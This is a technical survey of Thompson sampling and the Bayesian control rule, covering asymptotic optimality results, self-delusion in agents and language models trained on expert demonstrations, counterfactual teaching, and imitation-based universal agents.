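In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that draws an environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for it for one *effective horizon*. This is the number of steps after which only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight remains, so an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards keeps each sample longer. If each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent keeps each sample for 459 steps. The value of $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero over time.

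Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that the expected gap between the value of its policy and the value of the best policy from the same history goes to zero over time. The set of environments can be infinite, as long as it is countable and the true environment has a positive prior. The environments may have hidden states, depend on the whole past, and never return to where they started. The proof needs neither of Ortega and Braun's two conditions, which Leike and colleagues call "arguably quite strong". Ortega and Braun used boundedness to show that the true environment's posterior doesn't go to zero, whereas Leike and colleagues use an earlier lemma by Marcus Hutter to show that this holds whatever policy the agent follows.

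Leike and colleagues' conclusion is also weaker in one respect. Ortega and Braun prove that the action probabilities converge in almost every run, whereas Leike and colleagues show that their agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, though the probability of making one goes to zero. In their example, one action gives a steady reward. There are infinitely many rival hypotheses, and under the $k$-th, a detour of two moves leads to something better after step $k$. Nothing before step $k$ can refute it, so there is always an untested rival to draw. When the agent draws one, it makes the first move, and because it keeps the same sample, it also makes the second, when turning back would be better. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing at every step would fix this, given strong assumptions about discounting, but redrawing at every step is also what made the agent so slow on the ten-in-a-row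 problem.

Asymptotic optimality does not protect an agent from disaster. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms whose doors lock behind it. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none, but they look the same from outside. An agent that enters the wrong room is still optimal from then on, because no action available there is better than any other.

Regret is the expected reward that the agent gives up over the whole run compared with the best policy for the true environment, so it does include the loss from choosing the wrong door. In the two-door problem, it grows by half a unit per step for every agent. Leike and colleagues therefore add an assumption of *recoverability*. If one agent behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the best policy, and another follows the best policy throughout, the difference between the values they end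 up with must vanish as $t$ grows. If the environment is recoverable and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time, regret is sublinear, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

With a fixed discount factor, the agent's horizon never lengthens, so the environment would have to let it recover from mistakes faster and faster. Even a maze in which the agent can always walk back doesn't meet this condition. Such mazes do qualify if the horizon grows, because the agent then has more time to repair old mistakes. Neither result gives a rate, so a user can't tell from them how long learning will take.

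### When a Bayes-optimal agent does better

A longer holding time doesn't help when no mode's policy includes the sensible action. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine on which lever 1 always pays slightly less than 1, one of $n$ other levers always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The winning lever is different in each mode, so Thompson sampling never pulls lever 1 and tries the others until it finds the winner.

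Suppose there are 100 other levers, lever 1 pays 0.995, and the discount factor is 0.99. A Bayes-optimal agent always pulls lever 1, so it never finds the best lever. After 100 pulls it has earned 0.5 less than an agent that knew the best lever, while Thompson sampling has earned about 50 less. After that, Thompson sampling earns 0.005 more per pull than the Bayes-optimal agent, so it takes about 10,000 pulls to catch up. Rewards that far away have almost no weight at this discount factor. Which agent did better therefore depends on whether one judges by discounted reward or by eventual performance.

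In principle, a designer could get close to the Bayes-optimal agent by adding a mode whose hypothesis is the mixture of all the others and whose policy is Bayes-optimal for that mixture. Leike and colleagues point out that the posterior probability of this hypothesis never changes, so if its prior is near 1, the agent would follow that policy most of the time. But the designer would have to compute the policy first, and would then have little need for the rule.

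### Sharper results, but only for bandits

*Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) analyzes the simplest setting, which has two levers with normally distributed payouts and a parameter that scales the spread of the agent's samples. If the parameter is at least the true noise variance, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, though at twice the true variance it grows twice as fast in the long run as at the correct value. At half the true variance, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulls, which is much faster in the long run. It is therefore safer to assume too much noise than too little. Ortega and Braun's grid-world agent also needed a noise level, which they set to 1, although they called their rule "parameter-free".

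*Thompson sampling* (2026) analyzes how often each lever gets pulled. It proves that in the Gaussian case a typical run follows the Lai-Robbins bound, the classic lower limit on how often, on average, a good method pulls inferior levers. For some other sampling schemes, the typical run differs drastically from the average because rare runs go very badly.

Leike and colleagues' proof doesn't work for continuous families, such as all possible payout rates, because each member has prior probability zero. For bandits, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) gives regret bounds that hold with continuous actions and parameters. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) argues that such bounds don't explain what Thompson sampling optimizes, and proposes an answer based on a stationary version of the regret problem. Ortega and Braun's relative-entropy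 criterion is an older answer that applies beyond bandits.

### When an agent's own action is evidence

All of these results assume that an agent learns nothing about its environment from its own choices. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build agents on the opposite assumption. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that specifies how both the environment and the agent behave. The agent predicts both its actions and its observations, and updates on both. Meulemans and colleagues considered treating actions as interventions but chose to condition on them instead, for two reasons. Conditioning opens up new ways for agents to cooperate, and it is closer to how current foundation models work, since these estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

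Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose the agent initially thinks that its copy will cooperate with probability $p$. If it treats its action as an intervention, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting $3p+(1-p)=1+2p$, so it defects whatever $p$ is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. If the agent instead conditions on its action, it infers that its copy will act the same way, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. It therefore cooperates, and each player gets 2.

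The Bayesian control rule defects, because defecting is the best reply under both possible modes. This is consistent with standard theory. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that agents based on Thompson sampling can learn to play approximate Nash equilibria with one another, in which no player can gain much by changing only its own policy. The only Nash equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

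The agent's choice and the copy's choice have a common cause, so this is not the self-delusion of the prize-or-frog problem. Exact copies are an extreme case, but Meulemans and colleagues argue that weaker similarities are common, for example between AI systems built from the same base model. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, always links the agent's policy to its environment, because a universe whose parts share code has a shorter description. They caution that a strong link in the prior doesn't guarantee better predictions in any particular universe.

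Ortega could reply that the disagreement is about the prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the prior treats the agent's policy and the environment as independent, updating on actions makes no difference to what their agent does. Each mode of the Bayesian control rule pairs an environment with a policy tailored to it, so the two are not independent. But that pairing describes the tailored agents, not the agent that actually runs.

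Meulemans and colleagues' convergence result for conditioning requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the prior gives positive probability to the real universe, including the agent's real way of choosing. Conditioning fails on the two-lever machine because the naive mixture doesn't meet this requirement. Every universe in the mixture contains an agent that already knows the better lever. The requirement is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on its prior, which must in turn include that policy. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with an idealized predictor that they prove exists. An agent using the Bayesian control rule doesn't need an accurate model of its own choices.

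A second reply still uses interventions but applies them to a different variable. If the two players run the same algorithm, the causal model should include that algorithm as a variable upstream of both actions. Setting it to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so an agent that reasons this way cooperates without treating any action as evidence. Ortega and Braun's remark that conditioning and intervening coincide for someone who settles on a whole policy in advance lends this reply some support. But the reply requires giving up the 2010 assumption that the environment is fixed before the agent makes its choices.

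Meulemans and colleagues' agents draw inferences from their own actions within a consistent mathematical framework, so Ortega and Braun's claim that such inference is logically inconsistent is too strong.

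## Using the rule with models trained on demonstrations and text

To run the Bayesian control rule directly, a designer has to write down every environment and compute a posterior over them. Ortega and his colleagues on DeepMind's Safety Analysis team later trained neural networks to do the same job without an explicit posterior. They also showed that the usual way of training a network on an expert's behavior can produce an agent that mistakes its own actions for the expert's.

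### Training a network to act as a Thompson sampler

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, begin with pure prediction. They trained a small network with memory to predict each toss in 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. Each sequence came from a coin with its own bias, which the network was not told. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after $t$ tosses with $n$ heads is that the next toss will be heads with probability $(n+1)/(t+2)$. The network was not given this formula, but it learned to track the counts needed to compute it. After training, its memory states formed a grid with roughly one point for each combination of head and tail counts.

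The same method can produce a network that follows the Bayesian control rule. The designer again supplies the operation modes and their prior. Training then repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw an environment from the prior without showing the network which one it is.
2. Have the network give a probability for each possible action, and draw its action from these probabilities.
3. Penalize the network by the cross-entropy between the tailored policy's probabilities for this step and its own.
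4. Let the environment respond to the network's action, store both in the network's memory, and go back to step 2.
5. At the end of the run, adjust the network's weights to lower the total penalty.

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The network outputs the rule's action probabilities directly, without first drawing a hypothesis. The tailored policy is the expert here, but it only supplies the penalty and never chooses an action.

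The method needs the right policy for every training environment. If the designer doesn't have these policies, Ortega and colleagues suggest training on reward instead. This aims at a Bayes-optimal agent but is much harder. They also warn that the network may behave unpredictably on sequences longer than those in training, and that in the worst case the number of histories it must distinguish grows exponentially with their length.

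### A noisy expert and five levers

It would be simpler to train a model to predict recordings of an expert and let it act by drawing from its predictions, but this fails. *Shaking the foundations*, the 2021 report by Ortega and colleagues that introduced the prize-or-frog problem, shows why with a five-lever slot machine. The best lever pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model has learned these probabilities but can't see which lever is best.

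Suppose the agent pulls lever 3 first and gets nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, the probability that lever 3 is best becomes

$$\frac{0.6\times0.25}{0.6\times0.25+4\times0.1\times0.75}=\frac13.$$

It was 1/5 before, so a failed pull has made lever 3 look better. If the agent treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+4\times0.75}=\frac1{13}.$$

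The chance of pulling lever 3 again is then about 0.27 for the agent that conditions and 0.14 for the agent that intervenes.

The agent that conditions on its own pulls can become more confident in a wrong lever because the expert's choices are stronger evidence than the payouts. Seeing the expert pull a lever multiplies the odds on that lever, against any other, by six. A payout multiplies them by three, and a failure divides them by three. If the agent treats its own pulls as the expert's, even a failed pull doubles the odds on the lever it pulled. Once it is nearly sure of a wrong lever, the odds on that lever against the best one tend to grow by about two thirds each round, whereas they tend to shrink by about a third for the agent that treats its pulls as interventions.

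Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 rounds for each method, in which lever 1 is the best. The agent that conditions on its own actions settled on lever 3 in one run, lever 2 in another, and lever 1 in the third. The agent that treats its actions as interventions pulled lever 1 in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. These runs are only illustrations, and they don't quite fit the stated model. In that model, no lever can have a probability above 0.6 of being pulled, yet one run contains 18 pulls of lever 3 in a row, which has a chance of about one in 10,000. The simulation may have used different settings, but the calculation above doesn't depend on the simulation.

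### A language model reading its own output

A language model predicts the next word of texts whose authors often knew things that the text doesn't mention. Write $\theta$ for this hidden knowledge, and suppose that a user writes the first word $x_1$, the model writes $x_2$, and the user writes $x_3$. The model should then believe

$$P(\theta\mid x_1,do(x_2),x_3)\propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1\mid\theta)\,P(x_3\mid\theta,x_1,x_2).$$

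A model trained only to predict text has instead learned the ordinary conditional probabilities, which include the extra factor $P(x_2\mid\theta,x_1)$.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell as the author. People who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was, so the model may continue as if its guess were an established fact.

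The effect is negligible if the rest of the text already determines $\theta$. For example, a model that summarizes a document in its context has little hidden information to be wrong about. Ortega and colleagues expect that many practical domains are like this, and that problems arise when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more.

They find the same error in systems that choose actions by conditioning on a desired result, such as a high score. Requesting a high score is a choice, but the model treats the request as evidence about the task, so it may overestimate the probability that the task is easy.

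### Measurements in language models

A direct test of whether a model follows the rule would need a hidden variable and two copies of the same text, one written by an author who knows the variable's value and one by the model itself. A model that follows the rule should learn about the variable only from the author's copy. Recent experiments on language models measure related effects.

The closest experiment is in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which gave Gemma 2 models a written description of a ten-lever slot machine and a history of earlier pulls in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96% of the time. The model with 27 billion did so only 14% of the time, and tended to choose the lever with the best record so far. The small model acted as we would expect if it treated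 the repeated pulls as an expert's choices, and Schmied and colleagues suspect that supervised pretraining causes this. But it may just copy whatever is frequent. A random policy produced the histories, so the experiment doesn't show how either model treats actions it chose itself.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models to play bandits, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. The trained models did about as well as Thompson sampling overall, but were more likely than untrained ones to stop exploring too early and fail badly. This failure probably has a different cause from that of the agent stuck on lever 3, though the two look alike. One of the teachers was the upper confidence bound algorithm, which chooses levers using only past pulls and payouts. The student can see these too, so the teacher's choices don't depend on hidden knowledge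 that could lead the student into delusion.

Other studies offer looser analogies. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that in long chains of simple steps, a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Removing older turns from the context helps, but asking the model to check its work doesn't fully fix the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier work on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters found that this effect doesn't depend on size and disappears when the models reason before answering. Perhaps the models treat the errors as a sign of a careless author. But a model's earlier errors can also be evidence that it finds the task hard, so learning from them isn't necessarily a delusion.

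In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the experimenters inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning saying that a second look at the grid had shown that another move was correct. When the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, the inserted sentence changed its preferred move every time. At 0.95 or above, it did so in 62.5% of cases. The model acted on an observation that nobody had made, much as a deluded agent does. But the sentence states outright which move is correct, so it might also persuade a reader who knew that someone else had written it.

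### Factual and counterfactual teaching

The remedy in the 2021 report extends the 2019 training procedure to models that predict both actions and observations. For observations, Ortega and colleagues use *factual teaching*, in which the model predicts what the environment will return and the penalty depends on the probability it gave the actual result. For actions, they use *counterfactual teaching*. The model gives each action a probability and samples one, which goes into the history. An expert who knows $\theta$ then reveals what it would have done at that point, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action. The training program then discards the expert's action.

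The five-lever machine shows why this works. Take all training runs in which the model first pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The model chose without knowing the best lever, so lever 3 is best in 1/13 of these runs, and the expert recommends it 14% of the time. The model learns to predict exactly that. If the expert had made the first pull, lever 3 would be best in a third of the runs, and the model would learn the deluded answer of 27%. In general, with $Q$ for the expert's probabilities, $P$ for the model's, and $\bar a$ for the expert's action, the average penalty after a given history is

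$$-\sum_{\bar a}Q(\bar a\mid do(a_{<t}),o_{<t})\log P(\bar a\mid a_{<t},o_{<t}),$$

which is lowest when the two distributions are equal.

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the penalty. The gradient must not pass back through the sampled action. That action affects which histories come next, and the expert is easier to predict in some histories than in others. If the gradient included this effect, the network could learn to lower its later penalties by choosing actions that lead to those easier histories, instead of only by matching the expert. If the gradient is blocked at the sampled action, each penalty corrects only its own prediction.

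DAgger, an older imitation method, also uses an expert's judgment about what to do in situations the student has reached. But it addresses a different problem, where a student's small errors can lead it into situations the expert's demonstrations never covered. That problem fades as the student gets better at predicting the expert, while self-delusion persists because even a perfect predictor of the expert's recordings will misread its own actions if the expert had hidden knowledge.

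A language model must treat the same word differently depending on who wrote it. Ortega and colleagues count the possible histories of three binary symbols and get 8 if authorship doesn't matter, but 64 if either side may write each symbol. A model for conversation would have to learn all of these cases, since nobody knows in advance who will write which word.

### Why recordings are not enough

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond during training. If the trainer has only recordings and the model samples lever 3 where the recorded expert pulled lever 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. The trainer could switch to a recording that begins with lever 3. But lever 3 is the best lever in 60% of those recordings, because the expert knew which lever to pull, and in only 20% of the cases where the model pulls it first.

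More recordings don't help, even if they contain every possible sequence, because the expert's knowledge influenced every recording. The trainer has to add assumptions about what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues left open how to build such assumptions into training.

### Retraining a model on its own actions

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can lose its delusions without an expert if it can try out its actions. They test this with a game in which the player opens a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten switches are the same in every game, while those of the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the full code and open the lock on the first attempt. A small transformer trained on their games learned the ten fixed settings, but it also learned to predict that the lock opens once the last switches are flipped, regardless of who flips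 them.

Douglas and colleagues then had the model play by itself and retrained it on these games, marking each game as a failure if the model hadn't found the code. Their measure of delusion, the relative entropy between the true and predicted chances of seeing the lock open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining mainly corrected the model's predictions, which is still useful because an agent that predicts it may have failed has a reason to try again.

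This seems to conflict with the 2021 report's warning that if a model's own text ends up in its training data, retraining will only confirm its delusions. The difference is where the outcomes come from. In the padlock games, the model chose the actions but the lock determined the results. A model that writes both the guess and the statement that the guess was right gets no outside correction. Counterfactual teaching is like the padlock games, because the model writes the history but the expert supplies the target.

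The model also needs a way to distinguish its own games from the expert's. In the prize-or-frog problem, the prize is in the chosen box in all of the expert's games and half of the model's. If a trainer mixes equal numbers of both without labels, the model will learn to predict that the prize is in the chosen box with probability 0.75, which is too low for the expert's games and too high for its own.

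Retraining also helps with a second fault, which Douglas and colleagues call *predictor-policy incoherence*. In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds every time always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among random players who win, only a third started with diamonds, because most players who start that way choose hearts later. A model that imitates these winners starts with diamonds only a third of the time, although it would then play the rest perfectly. The model is wrong about its own future play, not about the environment. Each time it retrains on its own winning games, the share of games it starts with diamonds rises, first to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy if the original players tried every action in every situation.

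### Extending the rule to all computable interactions

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) replaces the designer's list of environments with every computable program that could write the transcript of an interaction. Shorter programs get more prior weight. Each program assigns probabilities to both actions and observations. The agent applies the Bayesian control rule to these programs.

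This creates a problem that the 2010 version avoided by pairing each environment with a policy tailored to it. Two programs can make identical predictions about the world but prescribe different actions for the agent, so no observation can distinguish them.

In Ortega's solution, each question in a stream is followed by a slot for the answer, and a hidden coin flip assigns the slot to the agent with probability $\rho$ and to the world otherwise. The agent doesn't know who will fill the slot, so it has to use the same prediction in both cases. What it learns from the world's answers therefore also shapes its own.

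Let $\Delta$ be the relative entropy between the world's distribution for a slot and the agent's prediction. On average, that slot adds $\rho\Delta$ to the total for the agent's slots and $(1-\rho)\Delta$ to the total for the world's slots. If $\rho$ is constant, the expected total for the agent's slots is $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the expected total for the world's, or 4 times when $\rho$ is 0.8.

The total for the world's slots is at most $-\ln w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the program that describes the world. This is the same limit on prediction as for the original rule, in natural logarithms instead of bits. Writing $D_t$ for the divergence at the agent's $t$-th slot, this gives

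$$\sum_t E[D_t]\le\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(-\ln w).$$

If the world's program has a weight of $2^{-100}$, then $-\ln w$ is about 69, and with $\rho=0.8$ the bound is about 277. When every question has exactly one right answer, the expected number of wrong answers over an infinite run is also at most 277. Ortega shows that the agent can learn any computable rule for answering questions from a suitable stream of them, including a rule that maximizes reward. He therefore argues that purposeful behavior can be based on imitation, with reward as just one kind of observation.

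The coin flip must not depend on the answer once the history is known. If the world fills the slot when the answer is "yes" and leaves it to the agent when the answer is "no", the agent will learn to say "yes". The agent must also have no clue about who will fill the slot. In a chat format, the marker that opens the model's turn is such a clue, unless answers written by people also follow that marker.

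The theorem also assumes that the world's next symbol depends only on the transcript so far, regardless of whether the demonstrator or the agent wrote it. This assumption fails in a repeated prize-or-frog game where someone hides the prize anew each round and only the demonstrator sees where. The prize would always be in the box the demonstrator picked but only half the time in the box the agent picked, even if the transcripts up to then were identical. The bound therefore doesn't cover every case of learning from better-informed experts.

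Even where the bound applies, it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how serious they are, and $-\ln w$ could be enormous for a world as complicated as the real one. The target is whatever the world would have produced, good or bad. Ortega states that the results guarantee neither high reward nor safety.

Nobody can run the full agent, because no computer program can carry out its inference over all programs. Every computable agent fails on some computable interaction. An agent could handle every program up to a given length, but its own program would have to grow at least in proportion to that length.
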